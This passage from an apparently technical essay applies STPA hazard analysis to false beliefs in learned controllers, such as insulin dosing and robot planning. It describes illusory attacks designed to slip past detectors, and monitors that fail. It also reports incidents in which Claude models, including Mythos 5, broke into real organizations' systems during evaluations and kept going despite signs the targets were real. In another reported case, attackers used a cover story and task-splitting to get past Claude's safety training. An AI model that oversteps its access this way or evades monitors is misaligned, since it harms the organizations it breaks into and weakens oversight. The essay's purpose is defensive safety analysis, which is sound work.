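The experiment also used a separate probe to identify the false belief that the attack planted. From the network's encoding of the altered picture, the probe's estimate put the block at the attackers' chosen position in 73% to 95% of scenes, while its estimate of the agent's position moved by only a few pixels. The planner then acted in line with the false block position. There was no such evidence for the robots confused by a patterned ball, and here the process-model explanation fits well. Altering the live camera picture created a false belief about the present state, while altering the goal picture created one about what the planner was supposed to achieve and did about the same damage. The attackers needed full access to the weights of the network's encoder, which its developers had published.

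### Errors that agree with one another

Engineers often guard against a bad sensor by fitting several. If each of three glucose sensors is wrong once in a thousand readings, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong at once is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. Even this overstates the danger, because three separate faults would rarely produce the same wrong number. If a faulty sensor is equally likely to show any of 400 values, the second and third match the first only once in 160,000 such cases.

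Now suppose that all three sensors send their readings over one Bluetooth link, and that an attacker controls the link for one reading in 10,000. The chance that all three are wrong becomes

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000000001,

which is still almost exactly one in 10,000, or a hundred thousand times the earlier figure. The attacker can also make all three show 220, so comparing them reveals nothing, as with the falsified meters on the power grid. A fourth sensor on the same link would make the accidental term a thousand times smaller and leave the total practically unchanged.

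Accidents can also defeat redundancy if a single cause affects every sensor, as the unfolding of Mars Polar Lander's legs could have done. Safety engineers have long looked for such shared causes. Attackers look for them too, and can create one where the design had none, for example by using a stolen password that opens three separate links. Multiplying the channels' individual probabilities of compromise is justified only if breaking into one channel makes it no easier to break into the next.

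### Timing chosen for harm

A false high glucose reading may do little damage at noon, when the patient has just eaten and would notice the first symptoms of low glucose, but it could kill at three in the morning if glucose is already falling. If the patient is this vulnerable for two hours a day, a brief fault at a random time has a one-in-twelve chance of falling within those hours, whereas an attacker who can watch the readings can wait for them.

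STPA handles an attacker's choice of timing better than methods that rely on failure rates. Its hazards already assume worst-case conditions, so the analyst doesn't discount the danger because those conditions are rare. Young and Leveson therefore have a good case that the ordinary analysis already covers the attacker's timing. The problem arises later, when a manufacturer uses accident records to decide which scenarios to fix first.

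### False pictures that stay consistent

A careless attacker produces false readings that are inconsistent with one another. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studied attacks on learned controllers in a power system. One attack raised electricity consumption by nearly 10% with false readings that each looked normal. However, the jumps from each reading to the next were far from normal, and a statistical test on them exposed the attack.

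Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, worked out how an attacker could pass such tests. They imagine a victim that remembers everything it has observed and done, and checks whether its records still look like those of normal operation. Let P(τ) be the probability of a record τ in normal operation and Q(τ) its probability under attack. The usual measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

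KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log( P(τ) / Q(τ) ),

which is zero only when P and Q are identical. An illusory attack does as much harm as it can while keeping this number at or below a chosen limit ε. If ε is zero, the attack is "perfect", and no test on the victim's records can do better than guessing.

A minimal example has two starting states, the first occurring a third of the time and the second two thirds. The victim sees which state it is in and picks one of two actions, and the right one depends on the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the victim's average reward from 1 to 0. But the victim now sees the first state two thirds of the time, and after enough rounds it will notice. A perfect attacker always lies when the true state is the first, and lies half the time when it is the second. The victim then sees the first state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of rounds, as it would without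 an attack. It is deceived in two rounds out of three, and its average reward falls to 1/6.

For tasks that unfold over time, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks by choosing a false starting state and then applying the system's normal laws to it, using the victim's real actions. An attacker targeting an insulin controller would simulate a patient whose glucose starts at 220 and show the controller that patient's readings. When the controller gives two units, the simulated glucose falls as it should, whereas replayed readings would not respond to the dose. Every new reading would confirm the controller's dynamics model, but its belief about the patient's state would stay false. Only information from outside the channel, such as a finger-prick test, could reveal the deception. The attacker would have to begin when the sensor is first switched on, or shift the readings gradually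 from true to false.

The experiments used four standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The victim had an automatic detector trained on normal runs and set to raise a false alarm in 3% of them. It caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but very rarely caught the illusory ones. The researchers then counted any detected attack as a failure for the attacker. With detection counted this way, the earlier attacks did almost no damage and the learned illusory attacks did the most, though they had been weaker than the earlier attacks when detection was ignored.

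Ten people also watched a video of the normal system, then a series of clips, and said whether each clip showed the same system. They spotted the earlier attacks with high accuracy but called the illusory clips suspicious about as often as clips with no attack. With ten participants and short clips, this is weak evidence that people can't see a difference. An engineer who knew the machine well, or could press a button and watch what happened, might do better, although a perfect attack would pass that check too.

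An attacker that stays hidden can do less damage. In the two-state example, the victim keeps a sixth of its reward instead of none. A good detector therefore limits the damage even if it never raises an alarm, because the attacker has to avoid attacks that would trigger one.

Later researchers have mostly tried to apply the idea to images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the original method doesn't scale to image inputs. They used an image generator to produce false camera views that are realistic and fit the preceding ones. One version removes the pedestrians from a crossing but keeps the rest of the scene accurate. The other shows the car an imagined journey in which it has already passed the crossing. The attacks cut the agents' rewards by more than half and defeated every defence the team tried.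 The imagined journey is self-consistent but drifts further from the truth, so a driver with any independent knowledge of the car's position could detect it more easily.

*CIVA* (2026) uses an adapted illusory attack as a baseline, but replaces the condition on whole records with a penalty for deviating from a single predicted image. The penalty is easier to compute but does not provide the original condition's guarantee.

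LeWorldModel has a monitor that raises an alarm when a picture differs from what the network predicted. Bhosikar and colleagues found that the monitor can detect isolated false pictures but is poor at detecting false sequences that stay consistent over time. It never flagged an altered goal picture, because the planner makes no prediction about the goal.

### Attackers who respond to the fix

The shaking of a lander's legs does not adapt once programmers have taught the lander to ignore it, whereas KataGo's opponents found new ways to win after each repair. Fewer accidents are therefore good evidence that a safety fix works, but fewer known attacks may only mean that the attackers have not yet tried again.

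Some defences hold up. In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) attacked robot-control models that first predict a short stretch of the future, which a planner or safety check may then use. Slight, deliberate changes to the camera image distorted the predictions up to 60 times as much as random changes did. A detector separated distorted predictions from normal ones perfectly by using the model itself to judge whether each looked natural. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it only by no longer distorting the prediction. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only four tasks.

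Chen and colleagues also found it hard to steer a prediction towards a different, chosen scene. All eight attempts failed to fool a program that checked the result, but all five attempts succeeded when the target was the same scene with a different instruction. The attack on LeWorldModel fits this pattern, since it moved only one block. It seems easier to plant a false belief that differs from the truth in one detail than one that replaces the whole scene.

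LeWorldModel now has a defence as well. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) reports that the defence restored planning almost completely in two tasks, including the one with the block. It may not hold against new attacks.

### "This is an authorized test"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported two sets of events in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems believing it was taking part in a legitimate test. Attackers had planted that belief in one set, while in the other it arose from a mistake.

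Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed a mistake in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. According to their prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew. Three models reached the real systems of three organizations and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

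Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic identified the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. They also gave Claude the work as small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own.

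| | Exercises, 2026 | Espionage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the belief | A false statement that Anthropic put in the prompt by mistake | A cover story that attackers chose to get past Claude's safety training |
| Contrary evidence | Plentiful, because nobody was hiding it | Scarce within any one task, because the attackers kept back the purpose |
| Remedy | Check the isolation, state the limits, monitor, improve training | Ban the accounts, improve the detection of misuse, warn victims and authorities |

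In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents in the 2026 exercises mainly to an operational failure and a false belief. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements about them. Its researchers had taken each piece of evidence from the most serious run, by the model Mythos 5, and shown it separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

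They then replayed the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one decision point, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It stopped following its original plan only when told outright that it was connected to a live public system. Over most of that range, then, changing the stated belief did not change the action, so the belief fails the standard of use. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and an STPA analyst would record recklessness as an inadequate control algorithm.

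The other two models behaved differently. An unreleased research model stopped in every replay where its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real, and in none where it began with a statement that the target was simulated, so a false belief explains much more of this model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A notice saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Its mistake about permission is the closest match to the belief that the spies planted in 2025. The espionage report includes no such experiments, so we can be less confident that Claude acted as it did because it believed the cover story.

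Mythos 5 also suggests that beliefs can be selected for their effects without an attacker. Soon after the model settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers to test questions acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it carried out the plan, almost none did. The belief that everything was simulated arose by accident, but it seems to have lasted partly because it allowed the task to continue.

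For the exercises, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends checking before each one that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. It also advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction remains valid if someone misconfigures the network, while the statement becomes a false belief. These steps would not have hindered the spies, who wrote their own prompts, and banning accounts would not have closed the open connection.

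Screening for cyberattacks works for both planted and accidental false beliefs, because it detects an attack regardless of why the model thinks the attack is allowed. A shared analysis of safety and security would recommend this approach. The programs that screen Anthropic's released models were switched off for the exercises, and Anthropic found that they would have blocked the three main incidents. A monitor that also read the model's reasoning did worse, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

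### Borderline cases

Suppose a design fault makes a glucose sensor read far too high when it gets very cold. Patients trigger the fault by accident on winter nights. Then an attacker learns of it and chills the sensor on purpose. The fault is accidental, but the false belief it causes on that occasion is planted. An analyst needs only one entry for the fault and one repair for the sensor, but two estimates of how often the fault will cause harm. That frequency depends on the weather until an attacker discovers the fault, and then on who knows about it. The risk can therefore jump when someone publishes the fault, even though the device has not changed.

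Jamming that only adds noise is deliberate, but the attacker does not choose what the controller comes to believe. It resembles an ordinary fault, and ordinary remedies such as averaging help. If random noise typically moves each sample by 20 points, averaging 100 independent samples reduces the error to about 20 / √100, or 2 points. Noise can still do lasting damage if the controller learns from it. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an attacker who randomly disturbs an agent's observations during training, without knowing how the environment works. The agent learns a false dynamics model that the attacker did not design.

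An attacker can also plant a specific false belief by choosing when to jam a sensor, because many controllers keep the last good value when a signal disappears. For example, the attacker can wait until a patient's glucose peaks at 220 mg/dL after a meal, then jam the sensor while glucose falls to 65. The jamming noise carries no information, but the controller's process model stays at 220, the value the attacker chose.

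Planted and accidental false beliefs are hardest to tell apart when a natural input does as much damage as a crafted one. The straight-line glucose forecaster gave insulin to a patient whose glucose was steady at 65 when an attacker changed two readings to 61 and 69. If the sensor's own error is equally likely to be 4 points down or 4 points up each time, the same pair occurs by chance one time in four. The false belief, the dose and the remedy are the same in both cases, so an investigator with a single pair of readings cannot tell whether anyone planted them. Ten separate pairs like this in a row would suggest tampering, since chance would produce them only about once in a million times. An attacker who knew this could match the chance rate by altering only one pair in four, and could still choose which pairs to alter.

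## How analysts record beliefs they cannot inspect

Other engineers use the loss scenario to decide what to repair, so an analyst has to write something in it even when they can't tell what the controller believed or whether anyone planted a false belief. STPA has several ways to record a controller's beliefs, but they work best for controllers that people have programmed or can question.

### Variables and context tables

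The simplest notation is a list of variables inside the controller's box in the control diagram. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, uses the example of a train's automatic doors. The variables are whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. He notes that in software the process model usually consists of program variables, so an analyst can check the list against the code.

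The hazards determine which variables belong on the list. Because the doors could close on a person, the door controller has to track whether the doorway is clear. For the insulin controller, the hazards are glucose that falls too low or stays too high, and the list might be:

- glucose: low, in range or high;
- active insulin from earlier doses: little or plenty;
- meal: none, or one being absorbed.

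It is sensible to add "unknown" to each variable, since a controller without that value has to guess when a signal drops out.

Thomas then goes through the combinations of values in a context table and decides whether a control action would be hazardous in each. Here is a version for a two-unit dose of insulin, which merges his separate tables for providing an action and not providing it:

| Glucose | Active insulin | Meal | Hazardous if provided? | Hazardous if provided too late? | Hazardous if not provided? |
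|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| In range | Doesn't matter | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| In range | Little | Being absorbed | No | Yes | Yes |
| High | Little | Doesn't matter | No | Yes | Yes |
| High | Plenty | None | Yes | Yes | No |

The variables allow twelve combinations, and these rows cover ten. In the other two, plenty of insulin is active and a meal is being absorbed, with glucose in range in one and high in the other. The right dose is unclear in both because it depends on whether the patient took the earlier insulin for that meal. The controller needs more detail than the list provides. Thomas found a similar difficulty with the train. If there is a fire while the train is moving, opening the doors and keeping them shut are both dangerous, so he suggests giving passengers a way into the next carriage.

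An analyst can complete a context table without access to the network, because the table describes the patient. Hallajiyan and colleagues likewise consider the first three steps of STPA-Sec manageable for device manufacturers, since those steps rely on knowledge of how the system functions and how clinicians work. The table also shows that the controller must distinguish between any two contexts that call for different actions, but it can't show whether a learned controller does so.

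### Belief statements

In his later slides, Thomas writes each suspected false belief as a numbered statement. For the insulin controller, the first might be "PM-1: the controller incorrectly believes that the patient's glucose is high". He warns that naming the belief is usually not enough, because engineers also need to know how it could arise before they can prevent it. His prompts for finding the cause follow the four types of unsafe control action, but apply them to the updating of the belief:

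| Thomas's prompt | Example for PM-1 |
|---|---|
| The belief is not updated | The sensor signal drops out at 220, and the controller keeps that value while glucose falls to 65 |
| The belief is the default before any feedback arrives | After a restart, the controller assumes last night's high value |
| Feedback leads to a wrong update | Readings of 61 and 69 lead the controller to expect a steep rise |
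| The update comes too late or too early | The phone delivers the readings 20 minutes late |
| Updating stops too soon | The controller stops reading the sensor during a software update, before glucose has levelled off |
| Updating continues too long | The controller still accepts readings from an old sensor that the patient has taken off |

For conventional software, someone who knows the design can often quickly explain why the controller would make an unsafe decision. On one real project, Thomas asked the experts this question and got usable answers in under 15 minutes.

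An analyst can't answer as quickly for a learned controller without knowing which variables the network represents. The direct insulin controller might represent glucose, active insulin and meals separately, or it might represent only a blend of them, such as the amount of insulin the patient will need in the next hour. If it represents only a blend, PM-1 would refer to a variable that the network doesn't have.

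Even if a probe finds a representation of glucose, the representation may not divide glucose levels into the same categories the analyst uses. The analyst calls anything below 70 "low", but there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only to give good doses to have a boundary there. A statement that the controller "believes glucose is in range" may then not correspond to anything definite in the network.

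How the prompts about updating apply depends on how the network handles time. Suppose that every five minutes it computes everything afresh from the last two hours of readings, 24 in all. It has no stored belief that could fail to update, so those prompts apply only to the list of readings. A single false reading can directly influence the dose for two hours before it drops off the list. In a recurrent network, which carries information forward, the same reading might influence doses for much longer, and no programmer wrote a rule for when that influence should end.

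Analysts can still use the design to rule out some beliefs. If none of the controller's inputs contain information about exercise, the controller can't track whether the patient is exercising, whatever it learned in training.

### How researchers have adapted the notation

Research papers on STPA share no agreed notation for a learned controller's beliefs, though industry standards may contain one. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* selected 31 of 144 papers for detailed study. It lists many changes to the method, such as combining it with fault trees or model checking, but no notation for a network's beliefs. Only two of the 31 papers analyzed the system's development as well as its operation, and only five covered security.

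The survey's own proposal, DeepSTPA, extends the control diagram with control loops for the stages in which developers prepare data and train, evaluate and deploy the network. It also shows the layers inside the box that represents the network.

The example is an emergency braking system controlled by a deep Q-network. For each possible action, this kind of network estimates the total future reward, known as the Q-value, and the controller normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA finds that the system might not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds more specific entries:

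- the developer designs an incomplete reward function;
- the developer chooses wrong settings for training;
- a layer that scans the input in small windows uses windows or steps that are too large, and so extracts too little information;
- the highest estimated Q-value differs from the true one.

Only the last of these resembles a false belief. Suppose the network estimates a reward of 8 for coasting and 5 for braking, but coasting would hit a pedestrian and earn −100. The car coasts because of this false forecast, which counts as an explicit belief because the controller acts on it. The entry doesn't record why the forecast was wrong. The network might have missed the pedestrian or misjudged the stopping distance. A diagram of the layers gives the analyst places to look, but doesn't show what each layer represents.

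The recommended remedies for wrong Q-values are all changes to training, such as more varied data and extra reward signals. Engineers could apply them without knowing what the network had got wrong. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, written by DeepSTPA's own developers, rates DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA but also slower, costlier and more difficult.

Another adaptation, presented by Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020) in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, replaces the control loop with a diagram of how data flows between functions. Each function takes inputs, applies an algorithm in some computing environment and produces outputs. The analyst asks what happens if a function does not run, runs under improper conditions or runs at the wrong time. The analyst then looks for causes in the function itself, its inputs, its computing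 resources, its links and the way other functions call it.

Yu and colleagues tried both methods on a system that unlocks a car from a smartphone over Bluetooth. The data-flow version covered every scenario that STPA-Sec found and added others, such as an attacker who ties up the processor so that a function finishes late. The same people did both analyses, which they acknowledge might have influenced the results.

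For an insulin system, a data-flow diagram would trace each reading from the sensor to the phone, the cloud and the pump, and show where an attacker could alter, delay or eavesdrop on it. Eavesdropping alone causes no false belief, but it lets the attacker learn when one would do the most harm.

The data-flow version leaves out what the driver believes. In the STPA-Sec analysis of the car key, the driver might send a wrong command because an attacker has changed the phone's controls, or because the phone displays the car's state incorrectly. Only the second scenario specifies a false belief about the car, but Yu and colleagues match both to a single data-flow scenario, in which a legitimate user is fooled into using invalid or incorrect data.

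### Belief operators from logic

Logicians have a compact notation for false beliefs. Let B(p) mean that p is true in every situation that the controller considers possible. The insulin controller's false belief is then

glucose is low ∧ B(glucose is high),

where ∧ means "and". *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a logic of this kind, in which the situations that a system considers possible need not include the real one. It combines beliefs with a logic of time, so engineers could require, for example, that the controller never believe glucose is high when it has been low for 15 minutes.

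The formula makes the analyst's claim precise, but it doesn't help check whether the claim is true. The framework assumes a function that forms beliefs from partial observations and the system's existing beliefs. This function corresponds to g in the earlier notation, which an analyst of the direct controller cannot identify from the controller's inputs and doses.

The operators that researchers have applied to machine learning answer a different question. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, treats each possible test dataset as a possible world. The formula K(p) means that p holds in every dataset that an observer cannot distinguish from the actual one, or that someone could reach by a stated kind of change. In this notation, an engineer might write

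K(glucose is low ⊃ P≥0.95(forecast is low)).

If K covers every change of up to 4 points per reading, the formula means that the forecaster still recognizes at least 95% of low cases, whichever of those changes an attacker makes.

That requirement is useful, but the knowledge belongs to the people testing the network, since Kawamoto explains K as what "we know". The formula contains no statement about what the network believes, and the network could meet the requirement without having any beliefs. Kawamoto also leaves out reinforcement learning, properties that change over time and specifications for whole systems, all of which matter for a controller. Some basic statements, such as that a picture shows a panda, have no mathematical definition. Glucose is easier because a blood test can settle whether it is low.

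### An illustrative record

The record below is an illustration that combines parts of these notations and has not been tested in practice. Each entry records the belief, how the analyst knows of it, whether the feedback was false or misread, whether the belief was accidental or planted, and what observation would refute the entry.

All four examples explain the same unsafe control action, "the controller provides insulin when the patient's glucose is low". The patient's true glucose is 65. These are two entries for the forecasting controller:

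| | Accidental | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Glucose will be 220" | "Glucose will be 141 in 45 minutes" |
| How known | Output: the log contains the forecast, and the dosing rule used it | Output: the log contains the forecast, and the dosing rule used it |
| Feedback | False: the readings climb steadily to 220 | Misread: readings of 61 and 69 still show low glucose |
| Origin | Accidental: the sensor has drifted | Planted: someone altered two readings on the Bluetooth link |
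| What would refute it | The sensor proves accurate when tested, which would point to tampering | The sensor's own memory also contains 61 and 69, which would point to noise |

The direct controller needs more cautious entries:

| | Accidental | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Glucose is about 220" | "Glucose is about 220" |
| How known | Behaviour: the controller gives two units as soon as the patient logs a meal | Probe: it reads 218, and lowering that value reduces the dose |
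| Feedback | Misread, if the belief exists: the reading was a correct 65 | False: the readings rise plausibly to 220 |
| Origin | Accidental: the patient logged a real meal | Planted: someone replaced the sensor's readings |
| What would refute it | A probe reads about 65, and the dose stays at two units whatever value researchers write in | When a finger-prick test contradicts the sensor, the probe follows the sensor but the dose follows the finger-prick |

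The entry based on behaviour alone is a hypothesis, and the analyst should write the rival bad-rule account beside it. Without the last line of the table, an engineer reading the entry could not choose between them.

An observation may refute only one part of an entry. If the sensor's memory contains 61 and 69, nobody altered the readings on the link, but the forecaster still misread them. The analyst would change the origin to "accidental" or "unknown" and keep the rest.

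Each entry should also give the version of the network, because an entry based on a probe becomes outdated when developers retrain the network. An entry based on output stays valid longer if developers still train the forecaster to match the patient's actual glucose.

### Constraining actions instead

A sceptical engineer might delete the entry based on behaviour and ask why the others are needed, since analysts can measure the dose but often not the belief. Blocking insulin whenever glucose is low would protect the patient whether the controller had a false belief or a bad rule.

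Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues use it for the neural network that flies one aircraft into formation with another. They say traditional verification of such a controller might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, so they use a separate safety filter to check every command the network issues. The filter passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one.

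In symbols, the network asks for u_des, and the filter finds the command u that makes

|u − u_des|²

as small as possible, subject to a safety condition for each danger. For collisions, let h be the distance between the aircraft minus the minimum safe distance. The condition is

(rate of change of h) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α(h) is zero when the margin h is zero and grows with it. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but must stop shrinking when nothing is left. Suppose α(h) is 0.1 × h per second. With a margin of 500 feet, the aircraft may approach each other at 50 feet per second, and with a margin of 100 feet, at only 10. The filter needs no information about why the network wants to turn.

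The filter does, however, need to know where the aircraft are. It has its own process model, made up of positions, speeds, the minimum distance and the boundaries of the test area. In Hobbs and colleagues' control diagram, the airframe sends the same position reports to the filter and the main controller, although they describe run-time assurance as completely independent of that controller. Their STPA tables accordingly list a fault in these shared reports as a reason the filter might issue an unsafe command.

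Suppose the minimum distance is 100 feet and the true distance is 200 feet, but a false report puts the other aircraft at 600 feet. The filter calculates a margin of 500 feet and allows an approach at 50 feet per second. The true margin is 100 feet, which runs out in a little over two seconds.

Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to check whether each report is reasonable, given earlier reports and the aircraft's limits, and to alert the pilot if it is not. This would catch a sudden jump of 400 feet but could miss false reports that drift gradually from the truth. The safety pilot, who can look out of the window, is the truly independent check, and the test is flown only in daylight and good weather. The wingman in the test stands in for an unmanned aircraft, which would have no pilot on board to make that check.

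By design, the filter's process model also omits the turbulent wake behind the leading aircraft, so the pilot has to watch for that too. People enter the minimum distance and the boundaries by hand, so a typing error or a mix-up of units could put a false belief in the model even when every sensor is accurate.

### A safety filter for insulin

A simple filter for the insulin controller could limit each dose so that glucose should not fall below 70. If one unit lowers glucose by 50, then

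largest dose = max(0, (latest reading − 70) / 50).

Applied to the four cases in the illustrative record, it gives these results:

| Case | Latest reading | Dose requested | Largest dose allowed | Dose delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting sensor | 220 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two readings altered to 61 and 69 | 69 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Real meal logged at low glucose | 65 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Forged rise to 220 | 220 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

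The filter blocks the overdose in both cases of misread feedback but lets it through in both cases of false feedback. To protect the patient against false readings, the filter needs a source of information that neither the sensor fault nor the attacker affects, such as a finger-prick test.

A better filter would also account for active insulin, but this gives an attacker another belief to corrupt. Suppose glucose is 200 just after a two-unit dose that will lower it to 100. The filter should allow at most (100 − 70) / 50, or 0.6 units. If someone deletes the record of that dose, the filter allows 2.6 units. A request for one more unit then passes, and glucose falls to 50.

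Existing designs for insulin delivery depend on their sensors in the same way. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) derives safety monitors from Leveson's accident theory and tunes them on simulated runs. It defines a control action as unsafe if the action will lead to a hazardous state within the period it affects. But the controller estimates the state from sensor measurements, so a false reading can make a dangerous dose look safe. *GlucOS* allows for a malicious predictor that can request any dose, but assumes that nobody has attacked the glucose sensor or the pump.

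A constraint that doesn't depend on beliefs would have to be the same in every context. For insulin, that would have to be a fixed limit on the dose. But a limit high enough to treat a patient with a glucose level of 300 would be dangerous at 65, where the only safe dose is zero. Thomas uses the train doors to make the general point that a controller cannot be designed to give safe commands if it doesn't know the conditions related to the hazards. The rule "keep the doors closed while the train is moving" constrains an action, but something still has to determine whether the train is moving.

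The sceptical engineer is still partly right, because accurate feedback and a sound filter keep the patient safe even if nobody knows what the network believed. To predict whether the filter will help, the analyst has to determine whether the feedback was false or the network misread it. This requires the readings and someone competent to interpret them, but no probe of the network. The network's beliefs matter more to the engineers who have to repair it, because a filter that constantly overrides the controller leaves the patient without a working treatment.

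Insulin is also a favourable case, because a sensor reports glucose as a number that a filter can use directly. A filter that stops a car from hitting pedestrians needs their positions, and if it gets them from the driving program's own camera network, an adversarial patch can cause errors in both the filter and the driving program.

### Counting process-model scenarios

Analysts can also assess the value of recording beliefs by counting the loss scenarios those beliefs produce. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) reports such counts for a language system at The Aerospace Corporation, an American organization that supports space programmes. Managers there write weekly reports about their customers. One network picks out paragraphs with a negative tone, and a second looks for similar problems across customers. People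 then review those problems as possible risks to several space programmes at once.

The analysis covered 13 control loops and linked 69 loss scenarios to unsafe control actions. By cause, the counts are:

| Cause | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Flawed process model | 19 |
| Inadequate feedback | 25 |
| Inadequate control algorithm, unsafe input from another controller, or failure of the controller | 39 |

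These add up to 83, not 69, so some scenarios may appear under more than one cause. Flawed process models account for 28% of 69 scenarios or 23% of 83. Another 86 scenarios concern commands that went wrong after the controller issued them. About one in eight of all 155 scenarios involves a flawed process model.

The percentages partly reflect the analysts' procedure. They wrote exactly three scenarios for every control loop, one for each cause in that row, for a total of 39. If they had written two per loop, the process model's share would have been higher without any change in the system. The count also weights all scenarios equally, regardless of how likely or harmful they are.

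The two control loops that Crombie and Byrne show in detail have human controllers. In one, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news, and its process model concerns how well the training works. In the other, a developer tunes the network, and the process model is the network's false alarm rate. A developer who believes this rate is lower than it is may release a poor network. This scenario is useful, and an analyst can investigate it by asking the developer, but it gives no evidence about whether attributing beliefs to the network itself would reveal anything.

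The presentation's checklist comes closer to making the distinctions an analyst of a learned controller needs. It has separate entries for a process model that ignores or misinterprets feedback, for false beliefs about states, and for false beliefs about capabilities and dynamics.

A fairer test would give two teams the same learned controller and the same list of unsafe control actions. One team would write belief statements, and the other would work only with inputs, actions and constraints. A third group would then attack the controller and count how many of the successful attacks each team had anticipated. If the second team anticipated as many as the first, the belief statements would be adding little beyond extra documentation.
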